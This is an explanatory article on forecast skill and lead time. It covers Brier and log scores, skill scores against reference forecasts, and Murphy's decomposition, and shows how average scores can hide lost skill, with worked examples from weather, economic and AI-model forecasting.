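# Forecast skill and lead time: judging AI forecasters and predictions about AI risk

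## Lead time, Brier scores and skill

Forecast skill is a forecaster's accuracy compared with that of a simple alternative, such as always quoting the historical average. Lead time is the time between when a forecast is made and when its outcome is settled. The Centre for Humanitarian Data gives the example of a rainfall forecast for June that comes out in April, which has a lead time of two months. Skill usually shrinks as lead time grows, but at very different speeds, so some forecasts are useless beyond a few days while others are still informative after twenty-five years.

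Meteorologists developed most of the methods for measuring forecast skill, because they make forecasts every day and soon learn how those forecasts turned out. Political scientists, forecasting websites and AI researchers have since used these methods to judge forecasts about wars, elections and new technologies. These questions can take years to settle, and many come up only once.

### From opening to settlement

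A probability forecast states how likely an event is as a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%). Nobody can score it unless the question was precise. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use a clairvoyance test in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, under which someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what its words mean.

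One question that mostly passes the test is whether there would be a substantial military conflict between China and North Korea during 2014. It comes from a four-year tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored in the 2010s, and Merkle and Hartman (2018) describe it in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. Competitors gave a probability every day until fighting broke out or the year ended. Suppose the question opened on 1 January and one competitor said 4% that day, 2% on 1 July and 0.3% on 1 December. No conflict came, and the question settled as "no" on 31 December. Its question range, the time from opening to settlement, was 364 days, and the three forecasts had lead times of 364, 183 and 30 days. Because competitors forecast daily, a year-long question yields plenty of one-day and one-week forecasts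 along with the long ones.

The competitor's probability fell even though nothing had happened, because less time remained for a war to start. That is normal for a deadline question, which asks whether something will happen by a date. If the chance of the event is f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

so a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, to take the illustration that Tetlock and colleagues use, grows to 63.4% over a century.

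A question with a deadline can settle as "yes" on any day but as "no" only at the end, so nobody knows a forecast's lead time when making it. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting website, gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. A forecaster could exploit the possibility of an early "yes" by saying nearly 100% at first and lowering the number later, because if the landing came early, the average score would cover only the confident days. Metaculus prevents this by scoring every day between an early settlement and the planned closing date as zero.

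A state question asks how things stand on a given date, for example what approval rating a polling average will show for the president on 30 August. It settles on that date whatever happens in between, so forecasters know the lead time from the start.

### Scoring a probability

The most common score goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that weather forecasters were hedging, meaning that they announced whatever would earn good marks and not what they expected. Brier's remedy was to average the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. In today's yes/no version,

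B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability in forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and anyone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Brier's original formula also added the error on "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, and numbers on that scale need halving before a comparison with modern ones.

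The log score is the main alternative:

L = (1/N) × Σ ln(πᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. The best possible value is 0, and all others are negative.

A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse on average. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper.

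Many natural-looking scoring rules reward people for misreporting their beliefs. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that awards the probability given to the correct outcome, applied to whether a fair die will show a six. Someone who honestly says 17% averages 0.72, while someone who says 5% averages 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54 for the 5% forecast.

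For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why honesty pays. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term, (p − q)², is zero only when the forecast p equals the true chance q. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, give an example with q = 0.6. Alice forecasts 60% and has an expected Brier score of 0.24, while Bob forecasts 100% and has an expected score of 0.40. Counting right and wrong calls would rate them equal, since both would bet on "yes". No forecaster can reduce the second term, q(1 − q), so even Alice, who knows the exact chance, cannot expect a score better than 0.24 on such an event.

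Log scores separate extreme probabilities much more than Brier scores do. A forecaster who said 99% and was wrong has a log score of −4.6, and one who said 99.9% and was wrong has −6.9. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. Metaculus prefers log scores for this reason, because it wants to forecast rare and consequential events. The choice of score also matters when comparing a 1-in-100 estimate of a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 estimate.

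### When 0.05 is a good score

How much skill a Brier score reflects depends on how often the answer is "yes". If half of 100 questions come out "yes", a score of 0.05 is very good, because answering 50% every time would score 0.25. If only five come out "yes", a forecaster who answers 0% to every question without reading any is completely wrong on five and also scores 0.05. Answering 5% every time does slightly better, at 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

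The competitor in the Korean example would have scored a near-perfect 0.0016 on the January forecast for expecting that two allies would not go to war. *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, gives the similar example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Because a better score may just reflect easier questions, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that average scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same situations.

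The usual remedy is to divide by the score of a reference forecast, a simple forecast that needs little or no insight. The skill score is

SS = 1 − B / B_ref

with 1 for perfection, 0 for a forecaster who only matches the reference, and negative values for one who does worse. In the set with 50 "yes" answers, 0.05 gives a skill score of 0.8 against the base rate, the share of questions whose answer turns out to be "yes". In the set with five it gives −0.05. Brier's paper lists ten real rain forecasts that score 0.19 on the old scale, where saying 30% every time (it rained on three of the ten occasions) scores 0.42. The skill score is 0.55 on either scale, since the doubling cancels.

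### The reference decides the verdict

Five reference forecasts are common. The crudest gives every event a 50% chance. The base rate is harder to beat. A no-change forecast, which meteorologists call persistence, assumes that tomorrow will look like today, and a trend forecast extends the recent direction of change. Where people trade contracts on the outcome, the market price also serves as a forecast and reflects news as it arrives.

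A forecaster's skill score can change greatly with the reference it is measured against. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave AI language models only the text of questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked for probabilities. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from the company Anthropic, scored 0.183 on about 1,500 questions that settled after its training data ended. That is a skill score of 0.27 against 50%, but 0.15 against the base rate, which scores 0.216. In a different test, Yang and colleagues gave models news reports and market prices. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.184, a skill score of 0.26 against 50%. The market itself scored 0.187, so GPT-5's skill against the market was below 0.02, well inside the margin of error.

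No baseline for measuring skill is neutral. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that no proper score that averages over single forecasts can give all constant forecasts the same score. Some unskilled forecasts will therefore always score better than others, and a system can show skill against one and none against another. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best score any unskilled forecast could get. That seems right, though it is a stricter standard than most published comparisons apply.

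In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert similarly argues on practical grounds that the reference should be whatever forecast one would use if the real one were missing. The long-run average is often a poor substitute when the quantity has a trend or depends on its past values. Siegert tests this on forecasts of European summer temperatures one to three months ahead, using a score related to the Brier score for continuous quantities. The forecasts score 0.138 and the long-run average scores 0.22, for a skill of 0.37. A forecast based on the previous summer's temperature scores 0.18, and using it as the reference lowers the skill to 0.23.

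A reference forecast can be hard to beat at one lead time and easy to beat at another. No-change weather forecasts are hard to beat an hour ahead, but at long range their errors level off well above those of the climate average, according to *Forecast Error Growth* from ECMWF, the European weather centre. A forecaster who is compared with "no change" at every lead time can therefore still appear skilful after they have stopped beating the climate average. A skill curve plots skill score against lead time, and the skill horizon is the lead time beyond which the forecaster no longer beats the reference. Both depend on the reference as much as on the forecaster.

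Analysts usually compute the base rate from the same questions they are scoring, as Li and colleagues did. Forecasters could not have known that figure beforehand, so comparing them against it is slightly unfair to them. Using it also makes the skill score slightly improper, which means forecasters can gain by hedging, although Gneiting and Raftery note that this gain shrinks as independent forecasts accumulate.

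### Murphy's decomposition

Two forecasters can reach the same Brier score by different routes. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the routes in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score (1973)*. Sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. Group k holds nₖ forecasts, all of which say pₖ, and the event happens in a share fₖ of them. The base rate over all N forecasts is b. Then

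Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination

- calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × (pₖ − fₖ)²
- uncertainty = b × (1 − b)
- discrimination = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − b)²

Calibration error is the gap between the probabilities forecasters give and how often the events happen. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and it equals the Brier score of someone who always forecasts the base rate. Discrimination is the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. Murphy called it "resolution", a word that forecasting sites now use for the settling of a question.

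In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 20% chance of "yes" on five questions, one of which resolves "yes", and an 80% chance on five others, three of which do. The base rate is therefore 40%.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | "Yes" outcomes | Observed share | (pₖ − fₖ)² | (fₖ − b)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each group is half of the total, so calibration error is 0.02 and discrimination is 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The Brier score is 0.02 + 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.22, and averaging the ten squared errors gives the same number. The skill score relative to the base rate is (0.04 − 0.02) / 0.24, or about 0.08. This forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, but overconfidence in the highest forecasts cancels half of the resulting improvement in the score.

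The skill lost to miscalibration can be recovered. Had the forecaster said 60% instead of 80%, the calibration error would have vanished and the skill score would have doubled to 0.17. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can, in principle, always fix calibration but cannot add discrimination that the forecasts lack. The correction requires a set of past forecasts with known outcomes, which people who forecast decades ahead seldom have.

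The decomposition works better for rain forecasts than for political ones. Merkle and Hartman observe that a base rate means little across a mixture of topics. Whether a question counts as a "yes" may depend only on its phrasing, and rephrasing some questions changes both calibration and discrimination without changing the overall Brier score.

### Who forecasts, and how far ahead

Experts are the traditional forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues used a definition they call crude, counting people as experts if they had postgraduate training in the subject and saw it as central to their profession. A crowd forecast combines a group's separate forecasts into one. Metaculus publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and it beats most of the individuals who contribute to it. Superforecasters are people whom tournament organisers have selected for their record of top accuracy.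 In a prediction market, such as Polymarket or its US rival Kalshi, a contract pays one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%.

The newest forecasters are built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Some receive only the question, while others also receive recent news. In Prophet Arena, a test that Yang and colleagues built, a search program collects recent reports on each Kalshi event, and every model then gives its probabilities at set times before the event settles.

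Almost all of these forecasters' track record is short-range. Questions in the IARPA tournament stayed open for between a week and several months. Sports made up 76% of the events in Prophet Arena's 2025 results. When *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* appeared, Metaculus had only eight questions with forecasts made five years before settlement that could be given a Brier score.

Predictions about AI are often about events much further ahead. For example, *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* quotes a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. Claims that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe often have dates ten or more years away, or no date. A Brier score from forecasts of a few hundred football matches and monthly economic figures is evidence about a forecaster's skill, but at lead times of days and weeks.

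## Why skill falls with lead time

Skill falls with lead time even for a forecaster who makes no mistakes. A two-state model shows why it falls and how fast.

### A border crossing that opens and closes

Suppose a border crossing is either open or closed each month, and we want to predict whether it will be open t months from now. The base rate, p, is the share of months it is open over many years. Its persistence, L, is the chance that it will be open next month if it is open now, minus the same chance if it is closed now. If L is 0, the current state doesn't help predict next month's, and if L is 1, the crossing never changes. With p = 0.5 and L = 0.9, a crossing that is open now has a 95% chance of being open next month, and a closed one has a 5% chance.

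The best possible forecast for next month starts from the base rate and keeps a fraction L of the gap between it and the current state. Each further month multiplies what remains of the gap by L again. With s = 1 for a crossing that is open now and s = 0 for one that is closed,

forecast = p + (s − p) × Lᵗ

A forecaster who knows an event's true chance q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q). Here q is the forecast itself. Its average over open and closed months is p, and the average of its square is p² + p(1 − p)L²ᵗ. Subtracting one from the other gives

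expected Brier score = p(1 − p)(1 − L²ᵗ)

Someone who always quotes the base rate scores p(1 − p), so the skill score against the base rate is simply L²ᵗ. The base rate has cancelled out, and skill depends only on persistence and lead time. With L = 0.9 it falls like this:

| Lead time | Forecast if open now (p = 0.5) | Brier score (p = 0.5) | Brier score (p = 0.05) | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
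| 1 month | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.0090 | 0.81 |
| 6 months | 77% | 0.179 | 0.034 | 0.28 |
| 12 months | 64% | 0.230 | 0.044 | 0.08 |
| 24 months | 54% | 0.248 | 0.047 | 0.01 |

A Brier score of 0.0475 appears at both ends of this table. It is the score of an excellent one-month forecast, with 81% skill, for a crossing that is open half the time. If the crossing is open only 5% of the time, forecasts approach the same score at long lead times, as they settle at a constant 5% and their skill falls to zero.

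The forecaster in the table knows p, L and the current state exactly, and is perfectly calibrated at every lead time. So in Murphy's decomposition, calibration error stays at zero while discrimination shrinks as p(1 − p)L²ᵗ. As lead time grows, the forecaster becomes less able to tell one month from another and, because it knows this, moves its forecasts towards the base rate.

A forecaster who doesn't make that move does much worse at long lead times. Someone who always predicts no change, with full confidence, has an expected score of 2p(1 − p)(1 − Lᵗ). With p = 0.5 and L = 0.9, the score is 0.05 one month ahead, nearly as good as the best forecast. From seven months on it is worse than quoting the base rate, and it approaches 0.5, twice the base rate's score.

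### What speeds up or slows the fall

How fast skill falls depends mostly on persistence, L. The skill score drops below 0.05 after three months at L = 0.5, after fifteen months at 0.9 and after twelve and a half years at 0.99. L is hard to estimate from a short record. With p = 0.5, a crossing has a 54% chance of going a whole year without a change if L = 0.9 and a 94% chance if L = 0.99, so a quiet year is only weak evidence that a situation is stable for the long term.

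Climate scientists use a continuous version of the same model, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which a quantity drifts back to its average while random disturbances push it around. In *Stochastic thermodynamics and predictability of Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes*, Benincasa, Du and colleagues (2026) apply it to the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pattern of storms, wind and pressure that travels eastward through the tropics on a timescale of 30 to 60 days. They found that the oscillation became more predictable over the twentieth century, mainly because the random disturbances weakened. They also mention a common rule of thumb that treats a system as predictable until the correlation between forecast and outcome falls below 0.6. For the border crossing that correlation is Lᵗ, so by this rule the crossing is predictable up to a little under five months ahead, when the skill score falls to 0.36.

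Unlike the crossing, a quantity with a trend, such as the size of an economy, does not return to a fixed long-run average, so its past average is too easy a reference to beat. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, therefore recommend testing forecasts of such quantities on their changes rather than their levels.

Forecasts of a chaotic system get worse with lead time even when no outside event interferes, because small errors in measuring the system's current state keep growing. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) reviews estimates of how long a small error in a weather model takes to double, which fell from five days in a 1966 study to as little as a day and a half in a 2002 study. If errors doubled every two days at all scales, halving the initial error would extend the forecast by two days, and a thousandfold improvement would extend it by about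 twenty. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1969 that the gains can be smaller, because errors grow fastest in the smallest patterns. In some systems, better measurements eventually stop extending the forecast at all. Lorenz put the limit for weather at 16.8 days.

Shocks are events that the current state gives no sign of. The model already includes ordinary ones, since the crossing may close in any month. A shock that changes the base rate itself does more damage at long lead times, because by then the forecaster has only the base rate to rely on. Suppose the true rate of an event rises from 5% to 20% and a forecaster keeps saying 5%. The expected Brier score is then 0.1825, against 0.16 for someone who forecasts 20%, which gives a skill score of −0.14, even though no single forecast looks unreasonable.

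Benincasa and colleagues distinguish predictability that comes from knowing a system's initial state from predictability that comes from knowing the outside influences on it. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will be warmer than January. Forecasts based on outside influences can stay accurate much longer than the formula L²ᵗ suggests, provided that the forecaster has those influences right.

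Averaging over longer periods or larger areas usually slows the fall in skill, because fast fluctuations cancel out and leave slower ones that are easier to forecast. Buizza and Leutbecher found that weather forecasts stay skilful about half a day longer for each day of averaging. For temperatures roughly 1.5 kilometres above the ground in the southern hemisphere, skill lasted 16.5 days for the temperature at a given moment and 25 days for eight-day averages. They count lead time to the middle of the averaging period, so each average includes some earlier, easier days. However, the forecasts of averages were still significantly better when compared with the average score of the momentary forecasts over the same period.

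### Weather: two to four weeks

Weather forecasting is the best measured case. Buizza and Leutbecher estimated its skill horizon from ECMWF forecasts that started on 107 dates between July 2012 and July 2013 and ran for 32 days. Each forecast was an ensemble of 51 simulations with slightly different starting conditions, and the spread of the simulations gave the probabilities. The reference forecast was a set of 100 real weather sequences from the same season in the previous twenty years.

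A single simulation does badly at long lead times for the same reason as the no-change forecaster of the border crossing. It keeps predicting specific storms on specific days long after they have stopped matching the real ones, and its squared error eventually reaches twice the natural variance of the weather. An ensemble avoids this because its simulations spread out as the uncertainty grows, so its probabilities approach those of the climate record.

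Buizza and Leutbecher scored forecasts over whole ranges of temperature or wind with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as "above 10 degrees" and "above 11 degrees". They placed the horizon where the ensemble's advantage over the climate record stopped being statistically significant at the 99% level. The horizon was usually between 16 and 24 days for conditions at a given moment. It ranged from 23 days to beyond what could be measured with 32-day forecasts for sixteen-day averages. Lorenz's limit of about two weeks is therefore near the lower end of what forecasters had achieved by 2013, although Lorenz never meant it for averages or probabilities.

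Newer systems use AI models that learn from past weather instead of solving physical equations. Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, GEM-2 from the forecasting company Salient, in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*. They compared it with a climate record that favoured recent years to allow for changes in the climate. The comparison covered daily temperature extremes, rain, wind and air pressure, mostly over the two years to August 2025. GEM-2's skill declined smoothly toward zero as lead time increased to 40 days, much like the curve in the two-state model, and stayed above that of two leading physics-based systems throughout.

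*Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) examines which part of the Brier score worsens with lead time. It applies Murphy's decomposition to forecasts of British temperatures one to five days ahead, from November 2024 to January 2025. The forecasts came from a physics-based model from the UK Met Office, an AI model from ECMWF, and a blend of the two. Discrimination generally fell with lead time while calibration showed no appreciable trend, as the two-state model predicts for a good forecaster. But the study covers only five days of lead time in one winter. People who forecast rare political events lack a weather service's record of past errors, and may well lose calibration along with discrimination.

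### Lead time gained

If skill declines steadily with lead time, progress in forecasting means moving the whole curve to the right. Meteorologists often measure that shift directly, as how much further ahead a new system can forecast before its error equals the old system's.

Suppose one of two otherwise perfect forecasters of the border crossing always learns the crossing's state a month late. With L = 0.9, the late forecaster's skill is 0.66 instead of 0.81 one month ahead, and 0.065 instead of 0.080 twelve months ahead. The difference in skill shrinks to a tenth, but the late forecaster is one month behind at every lead time.

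According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), released in August with a paper in *Nature*, the company's AI model predicts a hurricane's path, strength and extent three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. DeepMind calculates that this extra day equals about a decade of progress at the pace of the past twenty years. The comparison used storms from 2023 and 2024, and a test on past storms is always easier to pass than a live season. However, Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported in September that the model's live forecasts of storm tracks were the most accurate of the 2026 season so far in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, ahead of the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center.

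Gains can also come at much longer lead times. Buizza and Leutbecher cite results showing that ECMWF could predict the Madden–Julian Oscillation about 27 days ahead in 2013, after gaining roughly a day per year since 2004. Over about the same period, the range at which it could predict the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that shapes European winters, grew from about nine days to thirteen. But a gain at one lead time doesn't prove a gain at another. DeepMind's comparison covers the first five days of a storm, so it cannot show whether the skill horizon for hurricanes has moved.

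### Economic growth: about two quarters

Economists have a much shorter record to work with, and the economy changes while they study it. Breitung and Knüppel tested the average forecasts from Consensus Economics' quarterly survey of professional forecasters for the G7 countries and the euro area. Their data ran from 1996 to 2016, at most 79 quarters per country, with forecasts up to six quarters ahead. They checked whether the forecasts' squared error was smaller than the variance of the outcome, which is the squared error of always predicting the average. They also checked whether forecasts and outcomes were positively correlated.

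For a typical country, forecasts of quarterly output growth were informative only 1.5 quarters ahead on the first test and two quarters ahead on the second. On both tests, the limit was two quarters for the United States and one for Japan. Forecasters seem partly aware of these limits. In 2016, for example, their longer-range forecasts of US inflation settled at about 2.3%, almost exactly the average for the whole period.

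Inflation forecasts appear to stay informative for longer, up to three quarters ahead, but mostly because the survey asks about the change in prices over a full year. A forecast for three quarters ahead therefore includes the current quarter, for which forecasters already have partial data. Someone who knew that quarter's inflation and assumed the average for the other three would also beat the long-run mean. Breitung and Knüppel conclude that forecasters have substantial difficulty saying anything informative about inflation beyond this. They also cite earlier work by Galbraith and Tkacz, which found that forecasts of output growth were barely informative beyond one quarter for quarterly changes and about four quarters for yearly ones. Averaging over a year again makes forecasts look informative further ahead, partly because some of the year has already happened.

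Governments can lengthen the horizon over which forecasts are informative by announcing their plans. When Breitung and Knüppel included the quarters around large changes in Japan's value-added tax, which the government had announced well in advance, inflation forecasts for Japan were informative for all six quarters ahead. When they excluded those quarters, the forecasts were informative for only three or four. Forecasters know the date of an announced tax rise and roughly its effect, so it doesn't come as a shock.

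These tests compare forecasts with the average over the same years, though the journal version, Breitung and Knüppel (2021), adds a comparison with the average up to the time of each forecast. Small samples are a more serious problem because they hide weak skill. Breitung and Knüppel simulated a quantity that returns gradually to its average, as in the continuous version of the two-state model, so the forecasts kept a little skill at all four lead times tested. With 50 or 100 observations, the tests found skill at all four in only 1% to 3% of the simulations, and most often put the horizon at a single period. The true horizons for growth and inflation could therefore be somewhat longer than the estimates, though skill in the extra quarters would be slight. *The trouble with predictions* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) notes that the staff of the euro area's central banks have published projections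 up to three years ahead since 2016, but for quarterly growth in the euro area, both tests found skill for two quarters.

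## How an average Brier score hides the loss of skill

The studies of weather and the economy measured skill at each lead time against a reference forecast. Forecasting websites and AI benchmarks often publish only an average Brier score, sometimes with a separate average for each range of lead times. This average can stay flat or improve at lead times where the forecaster has no skill left. Rare events, a changing mix of questions, deadlines and early settlement can each cause this, and each needs its own remedy.

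### Rare events

Forecasts of rare events can get good Brier scores without any skill, as the question about China and North Korea illustrated. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, someone who always forecasts 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, whether they forecast a day ahead or ten years ahead. Going from perfect knowledge to no skill therefore raises the expected score by less than 0.01.

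Real differences between forecasters are just as hard to see in such a narrow band. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 100 questions about a papal conclave, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The first is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.0099. The second scores 0.0085, which looks almost the same but is a skill score of 0.14 with the first forecaster as the reference.

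Averaging over rare and common events hides the loss in another way. In Paleka and colleagues' second example, 50 questions have a base rate of 50% and 50 have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every 5% question perfectly and says 50% on the rest scores 0.125. A second forecaster, who knows only the base rate of the 5% questions but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the 50% questions, averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. If the first forecaster lost all skill on the 5% questions at longer lead times, the average would rise by only 0.024.

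Dividing by the score of the base rate solves the first problem, but using one base rate for a mixed set of questions creates another. In Paleka and colleagues' mixture the overall base rate is 27.5%, and forecasting that for every question scores 0.199. Someone who says 5% to every question of the rare kind and 50% to every other question scores 0.149. That is a skill score of 0.25 at every lead time, because telling the two kinds apart requires no knowledge of how any question will turn out. Weather forecasters meet the same problem when they pool places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warn that many scores then show skill that comes only from the differences in climate. Giving each group of similar questions its own base rate fixes this, and here it reduces the skill score to zero.

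### A changing mix of questions

PredictionBook is a website where hobbyists have recorded forecasts since 2008. Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, collected 47,548 of these forecasts on 14,033 settled questions and sorted them by lead time.

| Lead time | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
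| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

People had better average Brier scores five years ahead than five months ahead, but nearly all of the improvement is associated with giving probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. The last column shows what they would have scored if events had happened exactly as often as they predicted. It falls almost in step with the real score, and the gap between the two stays between 0.022 and 0.024. People presumably gave more extreme probabilities on distant questions because the answers seemed more obvious.

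In Simpson's paradox, a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose a website has close contests, which stay open for one year, and unlikely events, which stay open for six. Forecasts on the close contests score 0.20. Forecasts on the unlikely events score 0.04 when less than a year remains and 0.08 when more than five years remain. If 90% of forecasts with lead times under a year are on close contests, the average score is 0.184 at those lead times and 0.08 beyond five years. The average score more than halves as lead time grows, even though forecasts on the unlikely events get worse.

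Rethink Priorities finds this explanation very plausible and cites an earlier analysis of PredictionBook and Metaculus. That analysis fitted a separate line through the forecasts on each question and found that scores generally improved as settlement neared. Yet forecasts on PredictionBook questions with longer ranges scored better overall, as Simpson's paradox requires.

The evidence within questions is fairly weak. On PredictionBook the pattern appeared only after the analysis dropped questions with fewer than ten forecasts, an arbitrary cutoff, and the fitted lines imply impossible Brier scores above 1 for lead times of more than a year. A simpler check subtracts each question's average score from the scores of its individual forecasts. Forecasts made further ahead then do worse on both sites, by a statistically clear but very small amount. Few PredictionBook users ever updated a forecast,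 and three people made 51% of the 9,230 updates, so comparing early and late forecasts on one question mostly compares different people. PredictionBook also lets anyone settle a question, including people who never forecast on it.

The long-range forecasts look worse on calibration than on average score. Rethink Priorities took everyone with at least 25 forecasts, split the data in half and fitted a linear correction for each range of lead times. By those equations, a PredictionBook forecast of 50% should have been 45% when less than a year remained and 32% when more than five years did. Dillon treats the equations as rough, but they agree with the calibration plots, in which events happened less often than people expected, especially at long lead times. Whether a score of 0.140 beyond five years shows any skill depends on how many of those questions resolved "yes". If 17% did, a constant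 forecast of 17% would have scored 0.141.

Rethink Priorities also scored the crowd forecast on 798 Metaculus questions, but the lead times in the table look wrong. The scores are 0.151 for "<1 year", 0.167 for "2-4" and 0.169 for "5-10". Dillon used the last two labels elsewhere for people who had made two to four or five to ten forecasts, and the discussion of calibration divides the same Metaculus data into under one year, one to two years, and over two years. Metaculus opened in 2015 and Dillon's analysis dates from 2021, so no ten-year forecast on the site could have settled. The last two rows most likely mean one to two years and over two years. If so, Metaculus scores worsened slightly with lead time. Each row still contains a different set of questions, so this slight decline is no better a measure of skill than PredictionBook's improvement.

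A question's topic can affect the Brier score more than its lead time does. In Li and colleagues' test of AI models on Polymarket questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on 34 geopolitics questions and 0.205 on 243 sports questions. That gap is almost five times the difference between PredictionBook's best and worst rows. If a benchmark's short-lead questions were mostly about sports and its long-lead questions mostly about geopolitics, its scores could improve with lead time for this reason alone.

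Forecasters also choose which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true chance is between 10% and 90%, even if they know that chance exactly. Comparing lead times only on the same questions removes most of these differences. If few questions have forecasts at every lead time, an analyst can at least compare questions on the same topic with similar base rates.

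### Questions with a deadline

Changing a question's deadline changes how hard the question is, even if topics and forecasters stay the same. Suppose an event has a constant chance f = 10% of happening each year, and a forecaster knows only that rate. The chance b that the event happens within T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is the uncertainty term, b(1 − b).

| Years to deadline | Chance of "yes" | Expected Brier score | Skill against someone who assumes 5% a year |
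|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 93% | 0.07 | 0.39 |

This forecaster has zero skill in every row when measured against the base rate for each deadline. The Brier score still worsens until it reaches 0.25 between six and seven years, when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and then improves as "yes" becomes nearly certain. Comparing only the one-year and five-year rows would suggest that accuracy falls sharply, while comparing only the ten-year and 25-year rows would suggest that it improves greatly. For an event with a 2% yearly chance, the score is worst at about 34 years.

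The last column shows skill that grows with lead time. Its reference is a forecaster who believes the yearly rate is 5%. One year ahead, the two forecasts are 10% and 5%, and the better one has little skill over the reference. Ten years ahead, they are 65% and 40%, and its skill is greater. In the persistence model, knowing the current state of the border crossing becomes less useful with each month of lead time, but knowing the true rate of an event can become more useful as lead time increases, provided that the rate stays constant.

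One remedy is to use the formula as the reference, with a yearly rate taken from the record before the forecasts began. Another is to replace the single deadline with a question for each year about whether the event will happen that year if it has not happened already. In the example, each yearly question has a base rate of 10% and an uncertainty term of 0.09, however distant the year, so raw scores can be compared across years. However, the later years have fewer cases to score, since only about 8 in 100 remain undecided at the start of year 25.

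### Questions that settle early

Suppose a website opens 1,000 questions about such events, each with a deadline six years away. After two years about 190 have settled, all as "yes", because no question can settle as "no" before its deadline. The table compares a forecaster who answers 90% on every question with one who gives the true chance, 47%.

| Forecast on all questions | Score after two years (190 settled) | Score after six years (all settled) |
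|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| 47% | 0.28 | 0.25 |

For the first few years, the exaggerator's score is almost perfect, while the honest forecaster scores worse than someone who always says 50%. A skill score against the base rate of the settled questions would not help. Those questions have all resolved yes, so always forecasting the base rate of 100% gives a Brier score of 0, and calculating the skill score would mean dividing by zero. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) names this distortion and reports finding it in Metaculus data. The bias comes from how the analyst assembles the data, so the analyst can remove it.

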